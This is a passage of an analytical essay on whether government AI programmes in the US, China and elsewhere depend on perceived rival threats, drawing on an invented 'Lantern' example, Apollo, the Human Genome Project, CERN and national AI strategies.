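# Whether state-led AI development programmes depend on perceived rival threats

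## What it means for a state AI programme to depend on a rival

A state-led AI programme is an effort to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for which a government sets the goals and provides a large part of the money, whoever does the work. The United States and China both run many of them. American officials often defend theirs by pointing to China. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, found that tension with the United States had turned Beijing's AI policy towards self-reliance. How much of this activity the rivalry produces depends on what each government would be funding today if the other country had no AI industry.

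Some cases look easy. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) responded to the spread of cheap Chinese models through American business with a recommendation to "Build the American Alternative", which would have had no purpose without those models. Federal grants for using AI in cancer research would presumably continue without a rival. Most of the money falls between these two cases, and any claim about whether it depends on a rival has to be a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different.

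### What governments fund

The definition depends on who sets a programme's goals and who pays for it, so it excludes OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, a private investment that RAND put at $100–500 billion. It also excludes export controls on chips, which are government policy but hold a rival back without developing any AI.

Research grants are at the modest end of what remains. They include those of the Genesis Mission, an American programme of AI for science to which federal agencies committed more than $5 billion in July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Subsidised computing lowers the price of the processing power that AI needs, and RAND lists computing vouchers among China's policy tools. Industrial policy, meaning state measures to build up a chosen industry, includes China's $8.2 billion AI fund for start-ups. In military procurement,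 the US Department of War has requested $29.5 billion in fiscal year 2027 for secure data centres and government-owned AI supercomputers, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). Congress decides how much of that request to grant.

A crash programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, would be at the far end. A crash programme spends heavily to move faster, for example by pursuing several technical routes at once instead of waiting to learn which one works. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the atomic bomb. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes an AI version with three features: the US government initiates it, private computing resources are pooled under it, and spending on computing reaches a share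 of national output similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at their peak. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts each programme at about 0.4 percent of output a year, or some $100 billion today.

No government appears to be running a declared AGI crash programme as of early December 2026, but the idea has had official backers in Washington. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed one in November 2024. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the proposal included no specific investment strategy. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites the phrase as typical of official talk. The newest American body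 is the Super Intelligence Force, which takes its name from the Trump administration's term for AI in general. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to write a report.

Sources disagree about how strongly China is pursuing AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project of the Party's planners. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and The Wire China found no signs of a major Manhattan-type investment. Even if Jamestown is right, a priority in a plan falls short of a declared crash programme. An undeclared programme is harder to rule out, since the Manhattan Project was itself secret.

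Size alone would not settle the matter either. The $29.5 billion request is under a third of the Manhattan figure. The Pentagon also plans to spend nearly $55 billion on a new group for drones and autonomous warfare, according to *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026). If the two sums do not overlap, they total about $84 billion, which is close to the Manhattan figure. But this money would go to drones and data centres, not to several bets on reaching one technical goal sooner.

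### Four kinds of dependence

A programme depends on a threat if, without the threat, it would not have existed or would have differed in timing, scale or form. It can depend on the threat in one of these respects and not in others.

Lantern is an invented state AI programme. Its government spends $4 billion on it in each of the five years from 2027 to 2031, with $3 billion going to a military computing centre and $1 billion to universities. Ministers believe that a neighbouring state is about to take a dangerous lead in AI. The table compares this case with four alternatives in which ministers never form that belief, one for each kind of dependence.

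| | Start | Spending a year | Spent by end of 2031 | Spent by end of 2036 | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern as it is | 2027 | $4bn | $20bn | $20bn | 75% |
| No threat, if existence depends on it | never | $0 | $0 | $0 | none |
| No threat, if timing depends on it | 2032 | $4bn | $0 | $20bn | 75% |
| No threat, if scale depends on it | 2027 | $1bn | $5bn | $5bn | 75% |
| No threat, if form depends on it | 2027 | $4bn | $20bn | $20bn | 25% |

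In the scale case, the threat accounts for $15 billion of the $20 billion. Crediting the neighbour with the whole programme overstates its effect by a third, which is an easy mistake just after a minister's speech about the neighbour. The existence and timing cases are hard to tell apart at first because both show zero at the end of 2031. Only the next five years distinguish a government that would never have built Lantern from one that would have built it later. This difference matters for AI because the technology changes quickly, and a government that starts five years late may buy something quite different.

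Budget totals don't show whether a programme's form depends on a rival. In the last row, the neighbour adds nothing to total spending but shifts $2 billion a year from universities to the military. Chessen and Martell compare two real programmes that differed in form. The Manhattan Project and Apollo took similar shares of national output, but the Manhattan Project was classified, military-led and aimed at a single weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian-led. They recommend the Apollo form for AGI as a better way to compete with China. The same rival can therefore be the reason for an open programme or a secret one, and a programme's secrecy is weak evidence that a rival made it secret.

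These kinds of dependence can also combine. A threat might bring a programme forward by two years, double its size and put the army in charge. Whether a programme depends on a threat is also partly a matter of how it is described. In the scale case, the programme would still exist without the threat as "a public AI programme", but not as "a $4 billion AI programme". Two people could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether Lantern "would have existed", which is a reason to ask how much of a programme, and which part, the threat explains.

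### Three further distinctions

Starting a programme and continuing it are separate decisions, and a threat may explain one without the other. Suppose that in 2029 Lantern's ministers learn that the neighbour has given up on AI. By then they have spent $12 billion, the computing centre is half built, and several thousand people work there. They may well finish it. In that case Lantern depended on the threat to start but not to continue. The reverse can also happen. A ministry might begin a programme to help industry and then, years later when the budget is tight, cite a rival to argue for keeping the money. The Manhattan Project is the best-known case, because Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready.

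A programme may also need a rival without needing the particular one it has, because another state, a substitute rival, would have filled the same role. If Lantern's ministers had no neighbour to fear but would have spent $3 billion a year out of worry about a more distant state, the neighbour accounts for only $1 billion a year, even if Lantern would not have existed without any rival. American defence spending has several possible substitutes for China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together as the threat behind its recommendations. That statement covers the whole defence budget, so it cannot show that any of the other three would have sustained the AI part of it. None of them has an AI industry like China's, so it is easier to imagine Russia replacing China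 as the reason to buy drones than as the reason to build an alternative to Chinese models.

The hardest of the distinctions is between a programme's cause and its justification, the reason given for it in public, which may or may not have caused it. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) urged "moonshot" programmes for AGI in order to beat China. The US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and lists the Genesis Mission underneath. But when officials announced the Genesis money in July 2026, most of the people quoted in EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) talked about chronic disease, cancer, scientific discovery and travel. The public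 justification for the same programme varies with the audience, and we cannot tell from either the website or the announcement why anyone decided to fund it.

A threat that a ministry cites only to justify a programme can still cause it. Suppose the ministry behind Lantern wants the computing centre for the jobs and does not believe the neighbour is a threat, but tells parliament that it is because this wins votes. If parliament believes the ministry and would otherwise have refused the money, then the perceived threat caused the programme. It is only a justification if parliament would have funded the programme anyway.

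### Why the belief matters more than the rival

The candidate cause in that example is the perceived rival threat, meaning decision-makers' belief that a particular state may gain a dangerous lead, whether or not the belief is true. Governments act on what they think is happening. Lantern's ministers would spend nothing in response to a secret laboratory they didn't know about, but they would spend the $4 billion if a mistaken intelligence report put the neighbour two years ahead, even if it had no laboratory.

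Jay Clayton, the American intelligence chief who leads the Super Intelligence Force, defended its aim by saying "The risk of not being first is high", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He was describing the danger of falling behind "adversaries", which one can believe in without knowing what any particular adversary is building. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, points out that the American story of a race assumes that China is sprinting towards AGI, and asks whether it is. According to Qian, the Chinese term for AGI could safely be read as "general-purpose AI" when Beijing used it in 2017, but no longer can in the five-year plan of March 2026. Even a careful analyst could read the new meaning into the old document and wrongly conclude that China has been racing towards AGI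 for nine years.

The real rival still matters because officials base their beliefs partly on what it does. It also does things unrelated to threat. Chinese researchers publish papers, and Chinese companies release cheap models that Americans download and use. Imagining a China with no AI industry would therefore remove the papers and models along with the fear. It is better to keep the Chinese industry in place and ask what Washington would fund if it did not expect China to gain a dangerous lead. The same approach applies to Beijing and the American industry.

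### Three views and what turns on them

One view is that governments will spend on this scale only if they fear a rival. Without that fear, legislators would fund some research and leave the expensive part to companies.

Others hold that governments would fund AI even without a rival, because they want economic growth, better science and stronger armed forces. On this view, a rival may change the speed, size or form of a programme, but not whether it exists.

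According to the third view, the threat is mainly a justification, and those who promote the race have other motives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists government contracts, looser regulation and investment returns among these motives, but acknowledges that some advocates are sincere.

The answer matters for diplomacy already under way. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By mid-November the two governments planned to work out ways to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems, but an emergency mechanism for serious incidents was not yet operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Days later the two leaders agreed that humans should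 always take part in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

A more ambitious agreement might try to slow the programmes themselves. If the programmes depend on a perceived threat, such an agreement could work, and so could better information, such as solid evidence that the other side is not racing. If they do not, neither would change much. In Lantern's case, the savings vary with the kind of dependence. If the programme's scale depends on the threat, reassuring the ministers before they start saves $3 billion a year. If only its form does, reassuring them moves money from the military centre to the universities but saves nothing. If another rival would replace the neighbour as the perceived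 threat, a treaty with the neighbour saves $1 billion a year. If the ministers would finish a half-built centre regardless, a treaty signed in 2029 comes too late to save anything.

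## The view that governments need a rival before they spend on this scale

Proponents argue that legislatures refuse to fund very large, risky programmes until a foreign threat makes waiting look worse than spending.

### Why legislatures hold back

A new technology often hurts a few identifiable people soon and helps everybody else later. Georgia Tech quotes the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor as arguing that the losers then turn to politics to slow it down. Lantern, the invented programme from the previous section, shows why they might succeed. Suppose its $20 billion would eventually bring 30 million citizens $30 billion in benefits, or $1,000 each, mostly after 2036, but would cost five established firms $1 billion each. The country would come out $5 billion ahead. But few citizens will campaign for $1,000 that might arrive in a decade, while each firm would be willing to spend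 millions on lobbying to keep its billion. Ministers facing an election in 2028 would suffer the political damage, and their successors would get the credit.

If ministers see a one-in-ten chance that the neighbour's lead will cost the country $100 billion, and expect Lantern to prevent that loss, Lantern's expected gain rises from $5 billion to $15 billion. A defeat could also come before the election, and it would hurt the five firms along with everyone else, so they have less reason to resist.

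Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, a 2021 article, turn this reasoning into a formal model. A government chooses how far to support a technology, *s*, from 0 (blocking it) to 1 (full support). Firms that would lose from the technology and consumers who would gain from it both offer the government money or votes, depending on the *s* it chooses. With probability *p*, the country then gets into a dispute with another state. The strengths of other states range from −γ to γ, so a larger γ means bigger gaps between strong and weak. The government ends up choosing the *s* that maximises

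3V(*s*; τ) + g_f(*s*) + g_c(*s*), where τ = *p*/γ

Here g_f and g_c are what the technology itself is worth to firms and consumers, and V is the expected result of disputes. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer from a defeat. More technology improves V, and improves it faster when τ is high. τ is high when disputes are likely, or when states are so close in strength that a small improvement can decide the outcome. Support for the technology therefore rises with τ, even if the firms' dislike of it doesn't change.

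### What comparisons between countries show

Taylor calls the condition that gets governments past this resistance "creative insecurity". A country has it when it perceives more danger from abroad than from political and economic rivalries at home. In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), Taylor argues that this balance of threats, rather than domestic institutions and policies, drives success in science and technology.

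*Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (Taylor, 2018) measures innovation mainly by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cite often. Between 1975 and 1995, countries whose military disputes escalated further, on a scale from threats of force to war, tended to innovate more. The link is modest. No correlation on Taylor's chart exceeds 0.35, so even the strongest would account for only about an eighth of the differences in innovation between countries.

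Taylor also scores each country's "threat balance" from 1, where domestic tensions dominate, to 5, where external threats do. Signs that external threats dominate include few strikes, low inequality, heavy reliance on imported food and energy, a recent history of foreign conflict and no recent civil war. This is very different from measuring whether a country perceives a rival. Few strikes and low inequality might help innovation even without a foreign enemy, and a country that has to pay for imported fuel may not fear any particular state. Canada and Switzerland both rank among Taylor's most innovative countries, though neither had a contest like the American one with the Soviet Union.

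An unsigned 2017 review of *The Politics of Innovation* adds that the case studies, which include Israel, Taiwan, Ireland and Mexico, rest on qualitative judgements of threat that historians could dispute. The reviewer also points out that an imminent danger would push money into immediate defence, so the threat has to be serious but slow to develop.

In *Innovation and Threats* (2020), Matthew Brummer calculates the threat to a country instead of relying on judgements of it. His measure is based on the power of states whose foreign policies differ from the country's own. He found that countries facing greater threats innovated more, and tended to do so at the frontier of defence technology. But ministers may not fear the states that score highly on this measure, and Brummer accepts that perceived threat needs separate study.

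The longest record comes from Milner and Solstad, who tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how fast each country's use per head grew, and compared this with how unevenly states shared the world's power. For each of *n* states they took its average share, π, of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. They then computed

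concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

The concentration measure is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. In practice it has stayed between 0.22 and 0.42. A fall of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, is associated with adoption growing by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26, or about 31 percent faster. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The effect grew by about 20 percent when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict.

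This is good evidence that international competition speeds up the use of technology, but it applies less well to AI programmes. An AGI programme would have to invent something, and Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the invention of their twenty technologies. They also tested a variable closer to the fear of particular states, the growth in military spending by neighbours and great powers. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in this variable adds only about 0.2 percentage points to yearly adoption, compared with 1.3 for the change in concentration. Under their theory, states face less pressure when power is very concentrated, as they say it was during the Cold War, yet the United States went to the Moon in that period.

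Their Swedish case is more relevant because it concerns public money. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts had failed too. The Crimean War broke out that October, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments. Officials had long known that railways could move troops, so the new factor was the danger. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15 percent of government revenue. The war was more than a thousand miles away and Swedish leaders did not at first fear an attack, so a general sense of insecurity seems to have been enough. Sweden would presumably have built railways eventually, so the war mainly affected the timing.

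### American technology during and after the Cold War

Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, makes the case from the American aircraft, nuclear power, computer, semiconductor, internet and space industries. In each, the armed forces paid for early work that companies could not justify. Boeing doubted that sales of a jet airliner would cover the development costs until it won an air force tanker contract, which solved the problem of financing the 707. By 1953 the army was funding about half of transistor development at Bell Laboratories, and as late as 1960 defence buyers accounted for almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales.

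Ruttan argues that companies hold back from developing radical technologies because the work needs decades of support and much of the gain goes to others. Civilian agencies could fill the gap, but their programmes have struggled to keep political support. A 1965 scheme that gave small businesses technical help lost its funding because of the Vietnam War, and the Advanced Technology Program, which shared research costs with companies, barely survived attacks in Congress after 1994. Health, agriculture and biotechnology are exceptions. In biotechnology, public science agencies and private foundations paid for more than 30 years of research before companies entered the field.

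For most of these industries, Ruttan claims only that they would have been "substantially delayed" without military support. The economist Jurgen Brauer doubts even that. He argues in *Review article* (2007) that the government could have given the money for computer networks to the civilian National Science Foundation and got an equally good internet. Satellites allow a rough check on the size of the delay. The first American satellite went up in January 1958 on a rocket derived from a missile, and another followed six weeks later on Vanguard, a rocket developed from weather research. But Vanguard is an imperfect guide to what would have happened in peacetime, because the White House was rushing it after the Soviet launches.

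In *America Inc.?* (2014), the political scientist Linda Weiss describes security agencies that see technological primacy as the surest guarantee of American safety. An agency that wants a lead over everyone does not need a particular rival, though it may need one to persuade Congress. Weiss's later article, *Re-emergence of Great Power Conflict and US Economic Statecraft* (2021), suggests that the rival matters. In her account, the strategic focus on technology began to fracture during almost two decades of dealing with much weaker enemies, and China's emergence as a credible rival revived it. Ruttan's figures fit the first half of this account, since military procurement had fallen to less than half its 1985 peak by about 2000. But the agencies outlasted the Soviet Union, so this is better evidence that the scale of their spending depends on a rival than that their existence does.

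### Apollo

No programme fits the view better than Apollo, although it did not follow automatically from Soviet success. According to Ruttan, President Dwight Eisenhower did not seem greatly alarmed when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. American spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union for more than a year, and Eisenhower thought Sputnik set a useful precedent for freedom of space. The launch led to the creation of NASA, the civilian space agency, and to more money for computing research. But Eisenhower left office in January 1961 without approving a Moon landing.

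John F. Kennedy also put off the decision at first. Then, on 12 April 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and the following week an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed. On 20 April Kennedy sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson a memo asking whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing, or whether any other space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised that the United States had an excellent chance of winning a race to a crewed landing, because a landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets had. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing before the end of the decade. He had decided to compete with the Soviets before he settled on the Moon as the contest the United States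 seemed most likely to win.

A recording of a private meeting helps show whether rivalry with the Soviets drove spending on the Moon landing or only justified it in public. In November 1962 James Webb, the head of NASA, told President Kennedy that the landing was one of the agency's top priorities but not the only one. Kennedy wanted NASA's work tied to reaching the Moon before the Soviets, and said, "I'm not that interested in space." He had no public audience to persuade. However, the two men were discussing NASA's budget, and Kennedy may have defined the goal narrowly to limit spending.

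NASA's share of federal spending rose from under 1 percent in 1961 to about 4.4 percent in 1966, then fell to about 1 percent by 1975. It is now below half a percent. The rise fits the view, but the fall is harder to interpret because it began about three years before the Moon landing, while the Soviet Union was still a rival. By then NASA had paid for much of the construction, and the Vietnam War and new social programmes were competing for the money.

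In September 1963 Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. This may mean that Apollo no longer needed a rival to continue, or that Kennedy, with relations improving after that summer's nuclear test ban treaty, no longer wanted to pay the whole cost. Congress's reaction is easier to interpret. Legislators had funded Apollo so that the United States would win, and they were not ready to fund a joint landing. Their next appropriations act for NASA barred the agency from spending money on one without congressional consent.

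Apollo's timing, scale and form depended on the race with the Soviet Union. Without it, there would probably have been no Moon landing in the 1960s, far less money and more use of robots. The crash programme would almost certainly not have existed, but the United States would probably still have had a space programme of some kind, since it was working on satellites before Sputnik and still has a space agency. No other country could have replaced the Soviet Union as the rival, because no third country could have put the first person in space. Kennedy mainly feared a loss of prestige, however. If a lead that threatens prestige counts as dangerous, a rival can set off a huge programme without threatening anyone's physical safety.

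### From the Moon to AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to AI in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that AGI is plausible by 2027 and that AI systems that can do AI research would soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Superintelligence would, in his view, give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He adds that China could catch up by stealing American models and building power stations faster, and that private laboratories cannot protect their secrets from a determined state. He therefore expects the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, which leaves two years for the forecast to come true.

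In this argument, the urgency and the need for secrecy come from the rivalry with China, but part of the argument would hold without it. Aschenbrenner also finds it absurd that a government would leave something so powerful to a start-up, an objection that would apply even if the United States had no rival. The case also differs from Apollo in that companies are already spending heavily to reach AGI, whereas no company was on its way to the Moon in 1961. If Aschenbrenner is right, fear of China would mainly decide who controls the work. The rivalry would be the reason for the state programme, but AGI might be developed with or without it.

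Chessen and Martell made a milder case in April 2025. They reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" and expect it to be useful in many fields. Their Apollo-style programme would pay for AI education, safety research, shared data and more energy production, which resemble the civilian programmes that Ruttan says Congress has trouble sustaining. They concede that a large national programme might seem unrealistic while Washington is trying to shrink the federal government, but argue that the United States needs one to dominate AI.

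### Threats that produced nothing

Ruttan's industries and Apollo have a weakness as evidence because they are all famous cases in which a threat coincided with a large programme. They leave out threats that did not lead to one. Brauer asks why Ruttan did not compare his industries with technologies that owed less to the military, such as container shipping. Brauer also points to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which received ample military funding but produced no new general-purpose technology.

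The view holds that a rival is necessary for spending on this scale, so threats that led to no such spending don't refute it. Only a programme of similar size without a rival would. The omitted threats still matter because they show how common threats are. Suppose a country feared a serious rival in 45 of the past 50 years and started ten large programmes at random dates. On average, nine of the ten would begin under a threat that had nothing to do with them. The United States was in much the same position from the late 1940s to 1991. Much of the early research in biotechnology dates from those years, so a simple tally would count it as a response to the Soviet Union.

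It is easy to find governments that faced a threat but did not start a large programme. Eisenhower faced the same rival as Kennedy, and was president when Sputnik was launched, but he did not start a race to the Moon. In the nineteenth century Japan took up railways while China held back. Brummer's *Innovation and Threats* cites research by Schmid and Huang that attributes the difference to how each country saw the link between railways and its security. A government that fears a rival still has to believe that the technology would help. Dall'Agnol (2024), in *Defence Economics and Innovation*, similarly models the success of large defence projects as depending on technical feasibility and domestic politics as well as the level of threat.

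The statistical studies by Taylor, Brummer, and Milner and Solstad avoid much of this problem because they include peaceful countries and uneventful years. But they count innovations and machines in use, many of which came about without a state programme, and none of the studies tests whether threats raise government spending on technology.

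## The view that governments would fund AI without a rival

Governments spend heavily on research for reasons unrelated to any rival. The US Congress gives the National Institutes of Health about $47 billion a year for medical research, mainly because voters want cures. People who think governments would fund AI without a rival believe AI has similar attractions, such as economic growth and better public services.

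### How other motives turn into money

In the previous section, the citizens who would gain from Lantern, the invented programme, had little reason to campaign for it. But its budget would also benefit some organisations immediately. If 20 universities share the $5 billion set aside for research, each receives $250 million, which is well worth lobbying for. Builders and chip suppliers have similar reasons to lobby. Even with no neighbour to fear, Lantern could overcome opposition from the five firms that stand to lose if the organisations it funds lobby as effectively as those firms do.

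Canada's national AI strategy of March 2017, often called the world's first, came about in much this way. Hemmadi (2022), in *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*, writes that American companies had been hiring away Canadian professors and students since about 2013, when Google bought a start-up founded by the Toronto researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students. University administrators and company executives lobbied for public money, and the government provided C$125 million. A former adviser to the innovation minister recalled that the strategy was "an easy one to back". Satisfying regional lobbies was harder, and the programme ended up with hubs in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal.

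Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses middle-class jobs, skills and investment, and does not mention a rival. Canada was competing for researchers, but mostly with companies from the United States, its closest ally.

Public services such as tax offices and hospital systems can buy AI from their ordinary budgets if they expect it to save staff time, without asking parliament for a national programme. Much of this spending would never appear in a count of AI programmes. Israel and Bangladesh both described automation in their 2024 strategies as a way to improve services and free workers for more valuable tasks.

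Concern for national prestige can lead a government to fund AI quickly. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in Seoul. Within days the South Korean government announced about 1 trillion won ($860 million) in AI funding over five years. The match had publicly embarrassed the country, but it had not given any particular state a dangerous lead.

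### When a technology is ready

Once the parts of a technology exist, several people often combine them at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that more than one person made independently. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes two of their examples. Five inventors had claims to the steamboat, and at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

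Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become nearly inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem, either because society needs an answer or because their science has led them to it. Governments can pay investigators to work on a problem, and they are more likely to do so when success looks close.

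Canada, China and Finland all published national AI strategies in 2017, and 95 countries had one by the end of 2025, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026). Another country's success can encourage a government to develop AI without making it feel threatened. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the cheap models of the Chinese company DeepSeek may have convinced some countries that they could build their own AI.

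However, feasibility alone does not explain very large budgets. Individuals could afford to build steamboats, but no other country has sent people to the Moon since the United States showed in 1969 that it was possible.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe instead offers a competition-based explanation, which he calls "military–economic adaptationism". Countries that adopt a very useful technology grow richer or stronger, and the others either copy them or lose ground. Eventually the technology spreads almost everywhere, including to countries whose governments disliked it. Dafoe's claim is about large scales, so a single government deciding next year's budget may still have plenty of choice.

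On this view, no single rival matters much. Suppose 20 countries could start a serious AI programme, and each has a one-in-ten chance of doing so in any year for reasons of its own. The chance that none starts is about 12 percent within one year and under 2 percent within two. Removing China or the United States from the list would change these figures only slightly. Once one country has started, the others also have an example to copy.

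But Dafoe's mechanism still depends on competition. It suggests that AI programmes would survive the loss of a particular rival, but not that they would survive if nobody worried about falling behind. The mechanism can also work without government funding, because economic competition pushes companies to develop technology too, and American companies are already doing so on a very large scale.

### The Human Genome Project and CERN

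The Human Genome Project, which determined the sequence of human DNA between 1990 and 2003, was a large programme with no military rival. Its American planners expected it to cost $3 billion over 15 years and promised that it would help doctors understand and treat disease. The project also served the interests of the Department of Energy, an early sponsor that studied the genetic effects of radiation and ran the nuclear weapons laboratories. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos laboratory, wanted new work for the laboratories in case the arms race ended.

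Milder forms of competition also influenced the Human Genome Project. Supporters in Washington warned that Japan might take the lead in biotechnology. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a private company, later called Celera, would sequence the genome in about three years. In response, the public project's leaders moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003. This rival affected the timing, but it was an American company and appeared eight years after the project began.

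CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has lasted much longer. Twelve states founded it in 1954 under a convention that rules out military work. They wanted to keep physicists from leaving for the United States, as Canada later wanted to keep its AI researchers, and to share the cost of machines that none of them could afford alone. The Cold War had some influence, since Washington encouraged the project partly to strengthen Western Europe. But the members have kept funding CERN in the 35 years since the Cold War ended. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and spent more than 4 billion Swiss francs on it.

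American physicists felt they had fallen behind after CERN discovered two important particles in 1983, and the Reagan administration backed a larger collider in Texas, the Superconducting Super Collider. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and the expected total had risen to roughly $11 billion. The overruns and the budget deficit explain much of the vote. Still, prestige had helped to start the project but was not enough to save it two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. CERN's members contribute according to national income under a treaty, so no single parliament could cancel its collider.

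All three were small next to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which each took about 0.4 percent of American output a year. The Human Genome Project's planned budget was about 0.003 percent. CERN takes less than 0.01 percent of its members' combined output. The Texas collider would have taken less than 0.02 percent, even at $11 billion over ten years.

### What countries give as their reasons

Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national AI strategies and found that 61 aim to build national capacity and 59 to make the country a leader in AI, while only 15 include national security among their goals. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, sampled at most 20 strategies and found economic competitiveness in 95 percent of them, scientific leadership in 90 percent and changes to the public sector in 70 percent.

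These counts probably understate fear of rivals. Faveri and Bhasin point out that a government may put military AI in a separate defence plan, as Canada has done. A strategy can also assume a competitor without mentioning security, because wanting to lead implies competing with others. According to *Strategic AI Governance* (2024), earlier research found that national strategies present AI as inevitable and use international competition as a rhetorical device.

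A strategy is also only a statement of intentions. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, notes that other evidence is needed to establish what governments carry out. Counting documents also gives Jamaica the same weight as Canada. The counts are good evidence that governments will start AI programmes without citing an enemy, but they do not show how much those governments would spend.

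The table compares some of the budgets. The shares of output are rough estimates, based on the assumption that governments spread the money evenly over the period listed, or over five years if none is listed.

| Programme | Money | Share of output a year | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2017 | C$125m | 0.001% | Jobs, skills, research talent |
| France, 2018 | €1.5bn | 0.01% | Research, industry, catching up |
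| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | about $20bn by 2030, including private money | 0.2% at most | An economy less reliant on oil |
| India, 2024 | about $1.25bn | 0.007% | Access to computing, local uses of AI |
| EU gigafactories, 2026 | up to €10bn of public money | 0.01% | Competitiveness, independence |
| Canada, 2026 | C$2.7bn at first | 0.02% | Growth, jobs, sovereignty |
| South Korea, 2026 | 10.1tn won in one year | 0.4% | Becoming one of the top three AI powers |

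From the start, France had mixed reasons for funding AI. President Emmanuel Macron announced the funding in March 2018 after a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Villani recommended concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence, and worried about France's reliance on American and Chinese platforms.

India put more emphasis on development. A 2018 government paper proposed using AI in health, farming and education. Much of the money in the programme the cabinet approved in 2024 is for giving researchers and start-ups cheap computing.

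The Gulf states fund AI mainly to secure an income after oil. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) lists Saudi Arabia among the countries whose strategies stress growth and a competitive advantage. The kingdom's $20 billion was a target for investment from all sources, so the government's own share is smaller than the figure in the table. Its sovereign wealth fund has since set up an AI company, Humain. The Saudi government also has no elected legislature to persuade. If governments need a rival mainly to win over reluctant legislators, as argued in the previous section, rulers who control their own investment funds should have less need of one.

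### The European gigafactories

The European Union's largest AI programme is a plan for "gigafactories", data centres big enough to train advanced AI models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised four of them in February 2025 and compared the plan to a CERN for AI, according to Forsal's *W Unii powstaną cztery gigafabryki AI. Jest zapowiedź KE*. American spending probably influenced the timing, since the promise came three weeks after OpenAI announced its Stargate project.

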